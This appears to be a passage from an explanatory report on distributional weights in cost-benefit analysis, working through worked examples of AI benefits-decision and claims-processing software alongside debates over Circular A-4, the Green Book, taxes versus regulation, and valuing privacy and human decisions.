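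The formula comes from a model in which a person with income *y* has a wellbeing of *y*^(1−*ε*)/(1−*ε*), for any *ε* other than 1. One more dollar then adds *y*^(−*ε*) to that person's wellbeing. The weight is this amount divided by the same expression for the reference income. The model relies on the assumptions that two people with the same income benefit equally from an extra dollar, and that a government should add up everyone's wellbeing.

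The table uses a reference income of $80,000, close to the median household income in the United States.

| Income | *ε* = 1.0 | *ε* = 1.3 | *ε* = 1.4 | *ε* = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 18.4 | 64 |
| $20,000 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 16 |
| $40,000 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| $80,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $160,000 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| $320,000 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

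### Where 1.4 and 1.3 come from

Economists infer the elasticity from choices that depend on how much more a dollar matters when a person has less money, such as how much insurance to buy and how much to save. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland 2025) gives a range of 1.2 to 2.0 from recent research. Acland, an economist at Berkeley, worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

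The figure of 1.4 is from the withdrawn 2023 version of Circular A-4. OMB considered six kinds of evidence, including surveys on how much more people with higher incomes would pay to reduce a risk of death. It didn't use a review by Acland and a co-author, which estimated 1.6, because the review included 75 estimates twice. OMB didn't publish a calculation combining the rest, so 1.4 is a judgement.

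The February edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* uses an elasticity of 1.3, which it attributes to a review of international evidence. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell had estimated the same figure in 2008 by comparing people's incomes with how happy they said they were. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists their estimate next to a later British one of 1.5, yet assumes 1.0 for discounting, where the elasticity matters because people in future will probably be richer. The British government was therefore assuming that the value of extra money falls faster with income when comparing people today than when comparing them with their richer descendants. *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury by Freeman and Groom (2026), found anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible and recommended 1.25 for both distributional weights and discounting.

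### The benefits office with weights

Suppose the 20,000 households that wrongly lose benefits each have an income of $20,000. At an elasticity of 1.4, their weight is 4^1.4, or 6.96. The treasury's gains get a weight of 1, as if they went to people with the reference income.

| Effect, per year | Who | Standard | Weight | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration saved | Treasury | +$60 million | 1 | +$60.0 million |
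| Benefits wrongly stopped | Households | −$40 million | 6.96 | −$278.6 million |
| The same money kept | Treasury | +$40 million | 1 | +$40.0 million |
| Time spent appealing | Households | −$6 million | 6.96 | −$41.8 million |
| Net benefit | | +$54 million | | −$220.4 million |

The gain of $54 million becomes a loss of about $220 million. Most of the change comes from the transfer, which no longer cancels out because the households' weighted loss exceeds the treasury's gain by $239 million.

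The treasury gains $100 million in all and the households lose $46 million, so the weighted net benefit in millions is 100 − 46 × 4^*ε*, which reaches zero at an elasticity *ε* of about 0.56. All the estimates given earlier are well above that, so an official can tell that the weighted total is negative without choosing between 1.3 and 1.4. The size of the loss is much less certain. It is $143 million at Acland's lower figure of 1.2 and $636 million at his upper figure of 2.0, and the difference matters if the office is comparing the software with other ways of losing or saving money.

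The weight of 6.96 is slightly too low for the benefits and may be too high for the time. The formula gives the value of one extra dollar, but a household on $20,000 that loses $2,000 values each lost dollar more than the one before. Under the same model, the average weight over the whole loss is about 7.5, which adds about $21 million to the total loss. If the $20 an hour is an average for the whole population, it already values a poor person's hour as highly as a rich person's, and weighting it would correct for income twice. Leaving the $6 million for time unweighted would reduce the loss to $185 million. OMB's final 2023 guidance told agencies not to weight the value of a statistical life for the same reason.

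In a real counterpart to the invented office, the Trump administration proposed in 2019 to restrict who could get food aid under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program. The administration's analysis counted billions of dollars in benefit cuts only as a transfer from recipients to the government, according to Equitable Growth (2023), an American research centre that studies inequality. With weights, those cuts would have counted as a large net cost.

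### Software that comes out better

Weights can also favour AI. A second tool might search the office's records for households that qualify for benefits they have never claimed. It would cost $50 million a year and find $30 million in benefits for households with the same $20,000 income.

| Effect, per year | Standard | Weight | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the tool | −$50 million | 1 | −$50.0 million |
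| Benefits paid by the treasury | −$30 million | 1 | −$30.0 million |
| Benefits received by households | +$30 million | 6.96 | +$208.9 million |
| Net benefit | −$50 million | | +$128.9 million |

This tool fails the standard analysis, which treats the benefits as a transfer and counts only the tool's cost. It passes the weighted analysis with a net benefit of about $129 million. An office that uses only the standard test would therefore buy the software that wrongly stops $40 million in payments and turn down the software that pays $30 million to people entitled to it.

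The first system also looks better with weights if it makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces. In the version where it cuts wrongful refusals by a third, weights raise the total from $63 million to about $200 million, because they count a poor household's gains as heavily as its losses.

### Whose incomes?

To use weights, an analyst needs to know who is affected and what their household incomes are. A benefits office is unusually well placed to find this out, since it collects claimants' incomes and household details to decide whether they qualify. An employer that screens applicants with software doesn't know the household income of the people it rejects, and a regulator writing a rule for thousands of employers knows even less. Blomquist, in *Advice on guidance peer review of draft Circular A-4 regulatory analysis*, warns that estimates for particular groups are hard to make when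 evidence and data are limited.

Acland proposes building a stand-in for the affected population from existing surveys. For a proposed American rule to protect workers from heat, he picked people in a large census survey whose occupations, industries and states exposed them to high temperatures. He then needed only a measure proportional to each person's benefit, such as hours spent in the heat, rather than the benefit in dollars. This produces a single weight for the whole group, which the analyst multiplies by the unweighted total.

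An analyst could do the same for claims clerks or warehouse staff monitored by software. This is worth doing because workers in low-paid jobs do not always live in poor households. Acland expected a high weight for workers exposed to heat but found 1.019, almost exactly the weight of the median household. For teachers in Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor children, he found only 0.713, because many live with someone who earns much more.

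Analysts often have only income bands, which cause errors of their own. The usual shortcut is to use the weight at the band's midpoint. For households between $20,000 and $40,000, that weight is 3.95 at an elasticity of 1.4. But weights rise faster below the midpoint than they fall above it, so if households are spread evenly across the band, their true average weight is 4.22. Acland suggests averaging the weights at the two ends of the band (4.80) and then averaging that with the midpoint weight, which gives 4.38. This is closer, though a little high.

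Such a correction doesn't help if the harm is uneven within the income band. Freeman and Groom simulated British incomes and found that the typical member of the poorest fifth had a weight of 3.44, measured against the national mean, while the average of the individual weights in that fifth was 4.08. An AI system whose mistakes fall on the whole group, or mainly on its poorest members, would therefore do more damage than the typical member's weight implies.

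Taxes and benefits matter too. Surveys often record income before either, which makes poor households look poorer than they are and rich ones richer. If the $20,000 in the example left out $10,000 in benefits, each household would really have $30,000 to live on. Its weight would fall to 3.95 and the office's weighted loss from $220 million to $82 million. (The reference income would also change somewhat after tax, which this calculation ignores.)

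Household size is the other large correction. One common method divides household income by the square root of the number of members, which gives a family of four on $40,000 the same adjusted income as a single person on $20,000. At an elasticity of 1.4, a dollar to that family then counts 2.6 times as much as a dollar to a single person on $40,000. HM Treasury tells officials to adjust for household size before applying weights. Acland notes that Hispanic Americans' households average 0.85 more members than those of other Americans, so an analysis that skips this step undercounts their gains and losses.

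A single year's income can also be misleading, because a household with savings may live comfortably through a bad year. A clerk who has just lost her job to AI might have no income, and the formula would give her an infinite weight. Acland limits weights to between 0.2 and 5, a range that covers about 85% of American households, partly because economists know little about how much a dollar is worth to people outside it. He admits the limits are arbitrary. With a ceiling of 5, the benefits office's loss would be $130 million.

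### Who finally pays?

Giving the treasury a weight of 1 was a simplification. Acland calculated a weight of 0.509 for American federal taxpayers, since richer households pay most of the taxes. With that weight, the software's yearly loss would grow to about $270 million.

But the treasury might not use the money to cut taxes. If it spent the $100 million on other households with incomes of $20,000, the gains and losses would have the same weight, and the software would show a gain of $376 million. The result turns negative only if the money goes to people with incomes above about $35,000. The second tool's result also depends on the treasury's choice. It would fail the weighted test if the government paid for it by cutting help to households with incomes below about $40,000. Analysts can seldom know what a treasury will do with an extra dollar, so one careful approach is to report the result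 for several possibilities.

When a business adopts AI, the weight on its savings depends on who owns the firm and who buys from it. The insurer that replaced 100 claims clerks saved $32.7 million over 20 years, and the clerks lost $8.6 million. A clerk earning $50,000 a year has a weight of 1.93, which raises the clerks' weighted loss to $16.5 million.

| Who keeps the saving | Weight | Weighted saving | Minus the clerks' loss |
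|---|---|---|---|
| Customers on the reference income | 1 | $32.7 million | +$16 million |
| Households that own shares | 0.447 | $14.6 million | −$2 million |
| All shareholders, including nonprofits | 1.032 | $33.7 million | +$17 million |

The last two weights come from Acland's work on a rule about talc in cosmetics. His assumptions were not exactly the same, so the totals are rough. He expected the owners of firms to be rich, but nonprofit organisations such as universities and charities hold almost 40% of American shares, and he assumed that the good they do is spread evenly over the population. That assumption raises the weight for owners as a group to about 1. If the clerks live with partners who bring their household incomes up to $80,000, their loss also returns to $8.6 million and the software passes in every row.

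An analyst has to ask these questions even when the same group pays and benefits, as with the talc rule. Consumers gained safety and paid higher prices, but those with lower incomes made the purchases that prices affected most. The weight was 1.397 on consumers' benefits and 1.957 on their costs. In Acland's illustration, a $10 million benefit becomes $14.0 million and a $9 million cost becomes $17.6 million, so the rule goes from passing a cost-benefit test to failing it.

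Gains and losses can also pass to people who had nothing to do with the original decision. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), a study by outside researchers, considers the problem of benefits passing into other markets. For example, a faster railway may raise rents near its stations, transferring part of the passengers' gain to landlords. If AI makes insurance cheaper to run, the gain could likewise go to customers, shareholders or the firm that sells the software, depending on how much competition each of them faces.

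Weights don't always matter this much. For the heat rule, they raised the ratio of benefits to costs only from 1.18 to 1.29, because the workers, customers and owners had similar incomes. Weights are likely to matter most for AI in public benefits, debt collection and other services that deal mainly with poor people.

### What the weights cannot reach

Distributional weights depend on income, but many of the harms people fear from automated decisions are unrelated to income. Suppose lending software overcharges an older borrower by $500 and undercharges a younger one by the same amount. If both have the same income, they have the same weight, and the two errors cancel out at any elasticity. If the older borrower earns $100,000 and the younger one $40,000, the weighted analysis shows a net benefit of about $950, even though the software discriminated by age in the same way.

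The same applies to race, sex and disability. Adjusting for household size picks up some differences between groups, as with Hispanic families, but only those that affect how far an income stretches. A disabled person who must pay for equipment or special transport gets less from the same income than someone without those costs, but the formula gives both the same weight. Acland says weighting by race or disability would be very different in concept and method. In Britain, HM Treasury refers officials to a separate legal duty to consider equality between protected groups. The weights also ignore whether a loss was deserved. Suppose the office's software made no mistakes and stopped $40 million in payments to households on $20,000 that did *not* qualify. Those households would still lose $279 million in weighted terms and the treasury would still gain $40 million, exactly as with the wrongful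 refusals. An analysis of Australia's Robodebt scheme would also have counted a dollar of genuine debt recovered from a poor person as heavily as a dollar of false debt. Whether to treat them differently is a question of standing, which income data can't settle.

Finally, a weight multiplies a dollar figure, and many of the harms have none. A weight of 7 would not put a dollar value on the stigma of a wrongful refusal, or on a family's relief at no longer having to fight one. Weights would also not have supplied a dollar benefit to compare with the $835 million cost of California's rules on automated decisions.

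Weights do change how large an unpriced harm must be to outweigh a saving. Suppose the software makes exactly as many mistakes as the staff did, leaving only the $60 million saving and the unpriced effects to compare, and that it assesses a million claimants a year, all with incomes of $20,000. In a standard break-even analysis, the software fails if the average claimant would pay more than $60 a year to have a person decide instead. Few people on that income could spare $60, so the software would probably pass however much they disliked it. With a weight of 6.96 on claimants' losses, the threshold falls to $8.62. Officials would still have to judge, without help from the weights, whether claimants would pay that much.

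## Why do governments rarely use distributional weights?

Since 2003 the British Treasury has encouraged departments to use distributional weights and has required analysts who leave them out to explain why. Yet Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026), in *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?*, found weights in only five of 489 British analyses of proposed policies from 2016 to 2020. They found none in 200 American analyses or in 218 from the European Commission.

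### What 907 analyses contained

These 907 analyses generally exclude taxes and public spending, where British officials may use weights more often. Cecot and colleagues closely read only the analyses that seemed likely to break down effects by group. For the United States, they kept the 54 analyses in which the agency had put a dollar value on at least some costs and some benefits, and found 45 of them. For Britain and the EU, they searched for the words "distributional" and "equality", which left 92 British and 98 EU analyses. They counted an analysis as breaking down effects by group if it examined, in numbers or words, how costs or benefits fell on a particular group of people, but not if it only mentioned this in passing.

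| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses in the sample | 200 | 489 | 218 |
| Read closely | 45 | 92 | 98 |
| Examined effects on a group of people | 17 | 28 | 15 |
| Gave net benefits for such a group | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Used distributional weights | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The third row has 60 analyses, about 7% of the total. That may understate American practice, since the share was 38% (17 of 45) among the analyses that the researchers read, and they did not read the less complete ones. The fourth row is less likely to be an undercount, because an agency that has not priced both costs and benefits cannot give net benefits for anyone. Two of the three analyses in the fourth row concern an American rule on methane from oil and gas wells on tribal lands and the rule's later withdrawal. The third is a European analysis of limits on workers' exposure to carcinogens.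 President Biden made equity a priority, but none of the analyses that Cecot and colleagues read from the first two years of his administration reported net benefits by group.

Of the five British analyses with weights, two concerned help with poorer households' energy bills, two rises in the minimum wage, and one energy efficiency in homes. The first four policies mainly moved money from one group to another, and officials weighted only one side of the transfer. In the 2020 minimum-wage analysis, they counted employers' extra costs at their face value of £1.7 billion and workers' gains at a weighted value of £2 billion. They also assumed that the rise would eliminate hardly any jobs. For comparison, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2019 that a $15 federal minimum wage would eliminate about 1.3 million. If workers do lose jobs, their losses need the same weights as the gains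 of those who keep them.

When OMB recommended distributional weights in 2023, it cited Britain's two decades of using them. Cecot and colleagues conclude that American officials had overestimated how much Britain used weights in analyses of regulation.

### Would taxes do the job more cheaply?

Many economists think a government that wants to help poorer people should do so through taxes and benefits rather than through its rules. For example, a rule delaying the insurer's software by two years failed the standard test because it cost the insurer $4.9 million and was worth at most $3.1 million to the 100 clerks. With the clerks' weight of 1.93, the $3.1 million becomes $6 million and the rule passes. But if the insurer installed the software at once and paid the clerks $4 million, the insurer and the clerks would each be $0.9 million better off than with the delay.

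In an influential 1994 article, Kaplow and Shavell made the general case for redistributing income through taxes rather than regulation, which Hemel discusses at length in *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance*. They argued that any policy that shifts money from rich to poor makes it slightly less rewarding to earn more. A rule chosen for this purpose also wastes resources whenever its costs exceed its benefits, a loss that a tax avoids.

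The reply is that the insurer may never pay its clerks the $4 million, because nothing obliges it to and a regulator usually has no power to make it. The only alternative to the delay may be no help for the clerks at all. The same problem arises for AI as a whole if its gains go mainly to the owners of capital, as in the worst of the four futures that Dynan and colleagues describe. A tax could share those gains, but only once a legislature passes it.

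*Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss* (Hemel 2024) gives two reasons why a legislature might not redistribute through taxes. A president who cannot get a tax bill through Congress can still direct federal agencies and veto laws that would undo their work, and voters may accept redistribution more readily when it does not come through taxes. Some legal scholars also argue that rules can depend on facts that a tax office cannot see. If software wrongly refuses a family benefits, that family may have the same income as one it refused correctly, so an income-based tax cut would not single out the injured family.

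Defenders of the standard method can reply, as Hemel points out, that a president who wants more redistribution can get some of it without Congress, through tax regulations and stricter enforcement. Congress may also respond to redistributive rules by making taxes less progressive. If it offset them completely, the rules would redistribute nothing in the long run and the unweighted total would be the right one. Hemel observes in *Wealth, Schmealth, Welfare, and Schmelfare* that using a weighted total implicitly assumes that Congress does not react at all. Partial offsetting seems more likely than either extreme, in which case the weighted total exaggerates the effect of redistribution.

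The argument from taxes is therefore strongest when someone has the authority and the will to make the payment. An analyst can test this by listing the payment as an alternative to the rule and naming who would have to approve it.

### Counting the cost of redistribution

Hemel also objects that OMB's 2023 guidance counted the gains from redistribution but not its cost. In his example, one person earns $100,000 and another earns nothing. The government takes 40% of all income and gives each person $20,000, leaving them with $80,000 and $20,000 to spend. It then considers a rule on oil refineries that gives each person $2 worth of cleaner air but raises petrol prices. The higher prices cost $1 for every $10,000 a person earns, so the richer person is $8 worse off and the poorer one $2 better off.

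The rule fails the standard test by $6. At an elasticity of 1.4, the richer person has a weight of 0.144 relative to the poorer person's weight of 1, and the weighted total is positive. But the rule also discourages work, because each extra $10,000 of earnings brings $1 more in petrol costs, like a tiny rise in income tax. Under a typical estimate of how people respond to taxes, the richer person earns $5 less and pays $2 less tax. If the government covers the lost tax by giving each person $1 less, the result changes again.

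| | Richer person | Poorer person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the rule | −$8 | +$2 | −$6 |
| The same, weighted | −1.15 | +2.00 | +0.85 |
| Effect including lost tax revenue | −$9 | +$1 | −$8 |
| The same, weighted | −1.29 | +1.00 | −0.29 |

With the lost revenue included, the rule fails even with weights. Hemel argues that agencies should either count both the gains and the cost of redistribution or ignore both, and he offers a method for estimating the cost.

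How much an AI rule discourages work depends on whom it protects. A rule that stops hiring software from rejecting older applicants may help poorer people on average, but it should do little to discourage work because people can't gain its protection by earning less. A rule that protects people who claim benefits could discourage work more, because they qualify by having low incomes. Even then, the effect may be small if few people consider the risk of a software error when deciding how much to earn.

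### Whose judgement is in the number?

In a comment on the 2023 draft, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), Sullivan raised another objection, warning that weights look scientific although "the value judgment is buried in the numbers". Officials might follow the formula without noticing that they were accepting a built-in judgment about how much more a poor person's dollar should count.

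Distributional weights also pose a technical problem because their formula assumes that two people get the same satisfaction from the same income, which economists cannot test by observing choices. They can estimate how fast the value of money falls as someone gets richer by watching how that person insures or saves. But a person who got twice as much satisfaction from the same income could make identical choices.

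Counting every dollar equally doesn't avoid value judgements. Silverman (2025), in *The Biden Administration's Initiative to Modernize Regulatory Review*, argues that all cost-benefit analysis rests on value judgements that its technical appearance hides. A defender could say that the unweighted total shows only whether the winners could compensate the losers, and that politicians should judge fairness. That is reasonable if politicians do then consider fairness. But an official who simply picks the option with the largest total has in practice decided that a dollar matters as much to a benefit claimant as to a millionaire. Silverman would go much further and have the public deliberate about values through the regulatory agencies, while economists advise on the cheapest way to reach the goals people choose.

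### Viscusi's case against the 2023 weights

Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University who was one of OMB's expert reviewers, accepts that a government may favour poorer people. But in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not…* (2024), he argues that OMB's formula does not represent how American society wants to do so. His examples use OMB's elasticity of 1.4 and a median household income of $75,000. In them, each household owns a house worth one year's income, and the government is deciding how much to spend on protecting houses from hazards such as floods.

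| Household income and market value of house | Weight | Weighted value of house |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 4.66 | $116,400 |
| $50,000 | 1.76 | $88,200 |
| $75,000 | 1 | $75,000 |
| $200,000 | 0.25 | $50,600 |
| $400,000 | 0.10 | $38,400 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.03 | $27,000 |

The weights value the cheapest house at more than four times the most expensive one. An agency that followed them might spend nearly $116,400 to save a $25,000 house, when giving the owner $70,700 in cash would leave the owner better off and save taxpayers $45,700. Under the same weights, taking a dollar from a millionaire is worthwhile even if a median household gets only three cents of it and the rest is wasted.

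Viscusi contrasts this with President Biden's promise not to raise income taxes on households with less than $400,000. He asks why a government that thought it wrong to tax these people more would count a dollar of benefit to a household earning $400,000 as less than ten cents. He considers taxes and welfare programmes better evidence of what society wants, because elected politicians debated and passed them. Economists could also work out which weights past government decisions imply. He expected any Republican or centrist Democratic administration to drop the 2023 weights, as the Trump administration soon did.

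Some of these examples are less damaging than they look. The $116,400 measures how much the loss hurts compared with a loss to a median household, and nobody would pay the owner that sum. Losing a home may well hurt a poor family more than losing a much more expensive one hurts a rich family. The campaign promise reflects one politician's view of what voters would accept. No legislature has voted for equal weights in cost-benefit analysis either, so Viscusi's test of public support also counts against the method he prefers. Still, the three-cent example is a serious problem for OMB, because few people who favour redistribution would accept that much waste. An elasticity of 1 would raise the figure only to about seven and a half cents.

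### The letter from past presidents

Viscusi was also one of 14 experts who wrote to the White House on 28 August 2023. All were former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, the field's professional association, or editors of its journal. In *Letter to OIRA Administrator on Circular A4* (2023), published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, they supported updating the guidance and assessing who gains and who loses, but wrote that the section on weights "is not appropriate to include in the guidance". Signers added in The Regulatory Review's *Promoting Best Practices for U.S. Regulatory Analysis* (2023) that some of the proposed changes departed from the best current economics.

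Viscusi describes the letter as the unanimous view of all the society's past presidents, but the most recent one, Blomquist, did not sign it. He explains in *Advice on Guidance* that he and the serving president did not sign so that nobody would mistake the letter for the society's official position. He would have signed if he had not been an officer.

The letter is good evidence that the profession had not agreed on weights when OMB wrote them into government-wide guidance. It is weaker evidence about whether weights lead to better decisions. Other economists and lawyers, including Acland, Liscow and Sunstein, have published detailed defences of weighting.

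### The value of a poorer person's life

Weights cause particular trouble in rules that save lives. Suppose a safety feature adds $9 to the price of a car and saves one life for every million cars sold. Hemel values a life at $10 million, so the feature is worth $10 per car and passes. Under the 2023 guidance, agencies weighted costs but not the value of a statistical life. For buyers with incomes of $20,000, the $9 would count as about $63 while the benefit stayed at $10. The feature would fail, so weights meant to favour poor people would count against making their cars safer.

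The reasoning behind this result is that someone with very little money may sensibly prefer to keep the $9. Yet surveys of Americans between 1981 and 2002 found that poorer people often supported health and safety regulation more strongly than richer people. The poorer respondents may not have considered what the regulation would cost them, but the surveys are a reason not to rely on the formula alone.

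Hemel examined the problem using a 2014 rule that required reversing cameras in new cars. He used weights with an elasticity of 1 and a middle estimate of the rule's cost. The rule had a weighted net loss of 204 million when he assumed that the value people put on their own safety rises in proportion to their income, but a weighted net gain of 56 million when he valued every life at $10.5 million.

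Standard cost-benefit analysis already contains a kind of weight that favours the poor, because it uses a single value for every life. According to Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, if people's valuation of safety rises in proportion to income, the single value is 1.9 times the value that would be assigned to a worker at the tenth percentile of income based on that worker's own valuation. But Viscusi argues that this justifies OMB's exemption of lives from weighting only if the valuation of safety rises faster than income, and most labour-market studies find that it rises more slowly.

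Hemel tentatively concludes that agencies should keep using the same value for every life and leave out weights. He worries about the message that unequal values would send, the information that weights require, and the possibility that officials and lobbyists could use them to steer the result. He also accepts that someone could reject weights for lifesaving rules but keep them for others. Under that approach, agencies could use weights for most rules on hiring software or benefit decisions, but not for rules on driverless cars.

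### Showing who gains and who loses

Many people who disagree about weights support the simpler step of reporting the effects on each group and letting officials decide how much they matter. Viscusi wants every agency to use the same income bands, so that readers can compare rules and agencies cannot choose bands that make their own proposals look better. Cecot and colleagues also favour reporting by group first, and see no harm in adding a weighted total if the method is clear.

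For the benefits office, the breakdown would show that households lose $46 million a year and the treasury gains $100 million. The software is therefore worthwhile unless a dollar matters more than about 2.2 times as much to those households as it does to the treasury. This break-even analysis makes the official responsible for judging whether it does. But an official can ignore the breakdown, whereas a weighted total would at least change the headline figure.

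A breakdown can also show that the standard method helps a disadvantaged group. Viscusi and Hamilton studied 150 hazardous waste sites in the American Superfund clean-up programme. They found that choosing clean-ups by a cost-benefit test would have cost less than the government's approach and protected more people, especially minorities. The government gave more attention to the highest risk any one person might face, while the cost-benefit test counted everyone exposed, including residents of densely populated minority neighbourhoods.

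### Why even a breakdown is rare

Agencies often lack the data they need to apply weights. Robinson stresses that guidance achieves little unless analysts also have the data and resources to follow it. A breakdown by income group can even be harder to produce than a weighted total. For the reversing cameras, if the value of safety rises in proportion to income and the weights fall in the same proportion, every life counts equally. The analyst can then calculate the total without knowing the victims' incomes, but cannot show how much each income group gains without them.

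Sometimes, though, the information exists and nobody has put it together. Officials and trade associations told Viscusi and Hamilton that their Superfund study was impossible, but the two researchers did it by combining the sites' coordinates, chemical concentrations, and figures on who lived nearby.

Agencies may also prefer not to know who gains and who loses from a rule. Cecot and colleagues cite a review of 24 Obama-era regulations by Robinson, Hammitt and Zeckhauser, who suggested that agencies skipped this analysis partly because of legal and political considerations, along with technical difficulties and a belief that the effects were too small to matter. A breakdown might reveal that a popular rule hurts poor households, and officials have little reason to publish that unless somebody demands it. Cecot and colleagues think researchers, or groups representing the people who would lose,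 could create that pressure.

For AI rules, the first obstacle is often finding out who is affected. California's economists counted the state's entire population as affected by its rules on automated decisions, a figure no one can divide into winners and losers. To separate the two groups, a regulator would need records from employers and lenders showing whom they assessed with software and the decision in each case. The benefits office already holds such records and could produce the breakdown itself.

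## Can dignity, privacy and unlikely disasters be given a number?

Distributional weights only work on harms that have a dollar figure, and harms such as the stigma of a wrongful refusal don't have one. Analysts can estimate a figure by surveying people about what they would pay to avoid the harm, or by inferring it from what they buy. If neither works, break-even analysis shows how large the missing figure would have to be to change the result.

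### Paying for privacy and selling it

Researchers have often tried the first two methods on privacy, and their results vary widely. For *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein ran a field experiment in a shopping mall with two gift cards. The $12 card linked purchases to the shopper's name, and the $10 card did not. Some shoppers received the $10 card and others the $12 card, and each could swap for the other card.

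The price people put on this small piece of privacy depended on which card they started with. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that 52.1% of those who started with the anonymous card turned down $2 to keep it, while only 9.7% of those who started with the tracked card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

For other goods, what people ask to give a thing up (willingness to accept) is typically 2.92 times what they would pay for it. In the gift-card experiment the ratio was 5.47, as *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) reports. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, found a wider gap in a survey of 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but wanted $80 a month to let others have it. (Sunstein, a law professor, ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012.)

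The choice between the two measures can decide the result. If each of California's roughly 30.5 million adults gave the median answer, a year of data privacy would be worth $1.8 billion measured by what people would pay for it, and $29 billion measured by what they would want for giving it up. The benefits office's software fails the standard test if the average claimant values a human decision at more than $60 a year. If claimants would pay $20 each, the software passes. At the gift-card ratio, the same claimants would want about $109 to give up a human decision they already had, and the software fails.

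Circular A-4 accepts both willingness to pay and willingness to accept, and the choice between them usually depends on who holds the right to begin with. If claimants are already entitled to a human decision, the software takes something from them, and the analyst should ask what they would accept for losing it. If they have no such right, the analyst should ask what they would pay for one. By this logic, a protection is worth more when a government proposes to remove it than when it first proposed to add it. HHS did the opposite with its disclosure duties for health software, crediting them with a benefit when it imposed them and valuing them at zero when it removed them.

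Neither survey figure is very reliable. The $80 is hard to reconcile with the prices in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025), a survey experiment that asked users of the social network X to sell their data for between $0.25 and $1.75. Offering money raised the share willing to sell by 12 to 25 percentage points compared with asking for a donation. In a marketplace, raising the price within that range did not increase willingness further, and a tool that removed sensitive details made no difference. Still, posts on X are mostly public already, and the buyers were university researchers. When the buyer was a private company, willingness to sell fell by five or six points.

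Other people refuse to name a price. *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* found high rates of refusal even among people who had chosen to see what their data would fetch, and a promised share of the profits did not make them more willing. Survey analysts who drop these refusals exclude the people who may object most strongly, but recording the refusals as zero treats an objection as indifference.

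### What markets can reveal

An analyst could check whether warehouses that monitor their staff with software pay a wage premium, as dangerous jobs do, or compare the prices of apps that do and don't collect personal data. This works only if people know about the difference and have a real alternative. An applicant often doesn't know whether software rejected her, and a claimant has only one benefits office to apply to. The method therefore suits consumer products much better than the decisions about jobs, loans and benefits that most AI rules try to govern.

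Where people do have a choice, they tend to pay little for privacy. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* reviews several studies in which people who said they worried a lot about privacy disclosed as much in simulated online shopping as people who said they didn't. In one version of a related survey, most participants would not pay a dollar to avoid advertising based on their behaviour, though in another version most would not accept a dollar to allow it.

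People may pay little for privacy because they care less about it than they claim, or because they doubt the payment would buy them anything, since they can rarely check what a company does with their data. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), an experiment on AI personalisation, gives some support to the second explanation. Participants could pay for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak. They were generally willing to cover the full economic cost of a leak, and those who used the personalisation would on average pay more than the label was worth to them in money. Because the guarantee removed the doubt and the consequences of a leak were simple to calculate, the result is good evidence on data security, which resembles insurance, but weaker evidence on the discomfort of being watched or profiled.

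### A person or a program?

The benefits office's break-even figure assumed that claimants would rather have a person decide, but many people would not. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), by the legal scholars Bambauer and Risch, reports that consumers prefer an algorithm in a range of situations, especially when it has some practical advantage. Their scenarios ran from winning a small gift certificate at a coffee shop to a hefty traffic fine, according to Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*

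Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, studied decisions about redistributing money between people. More than 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker, yet participants rated the decisions humans made more favorably. Whether an analyst should count the loss of a human decision-maker as a cost or a benefit could therefore depend on whether researchers ask people before or after the decision.

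Acceptance also depends on the system's features. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people in Britain about hypothetical systems for processing permit applications that differed in several features at once. High accuracy, a way to appeal, openness and lower cost all made a system more acceptable, according to a summary by KM4S, a Canadian website. For parking permits, people preferred limited human involvement to a human with wide discretion.

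Dong and colleagues studied the case closest to the benefits office, asking 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would give up for faster welfare decisions. The public generally tolerated a modest loss of accuracy. People who claimed benefits were less willing to accept AI, and people who didn't claim overestimated how willing claimants would be. An analyst who surveyed the whole population would mostly record the views of people the software will never assess.

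None of these results is a sum of money. A survey like the one on permits could produce one if the systems also differed in the fee charged, because analysts could then estimate how much people would pay to have a human involved. An agency about to spend hundreds of millions on automated decisions could afford to run such a survey of the people affected.

### California's $27

Break-even analysis can begin without a survey. California's draft rules on automated decisions would cost $835 million in their first year, or about $27 for each of the state's 30.5 million adults. The benefits would at least equal that cost if the average adult would pay $27 or more for everything the rules provide that year, including notice of automated decisions, explanations and the chance to opt out.

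An official can think about that question. Winegar and Sunstein's median respondent would pay $60 a year for data privacy, more than twice the first-year threshold, although data privacy is a different good. The threshold falls to between $4 and $8 after the first year, because the economists expected later costs of $125 million to $250 million a year. The narrower rules that the agency adopted in 2025 are estimated to cost $448 million over ten years, or about $1.50 per adult per year. Anyone who thinks these rules plainly cost too much has to argue that Californians value the protection at less than $1.50 a year, or that the cost estimate is too low.

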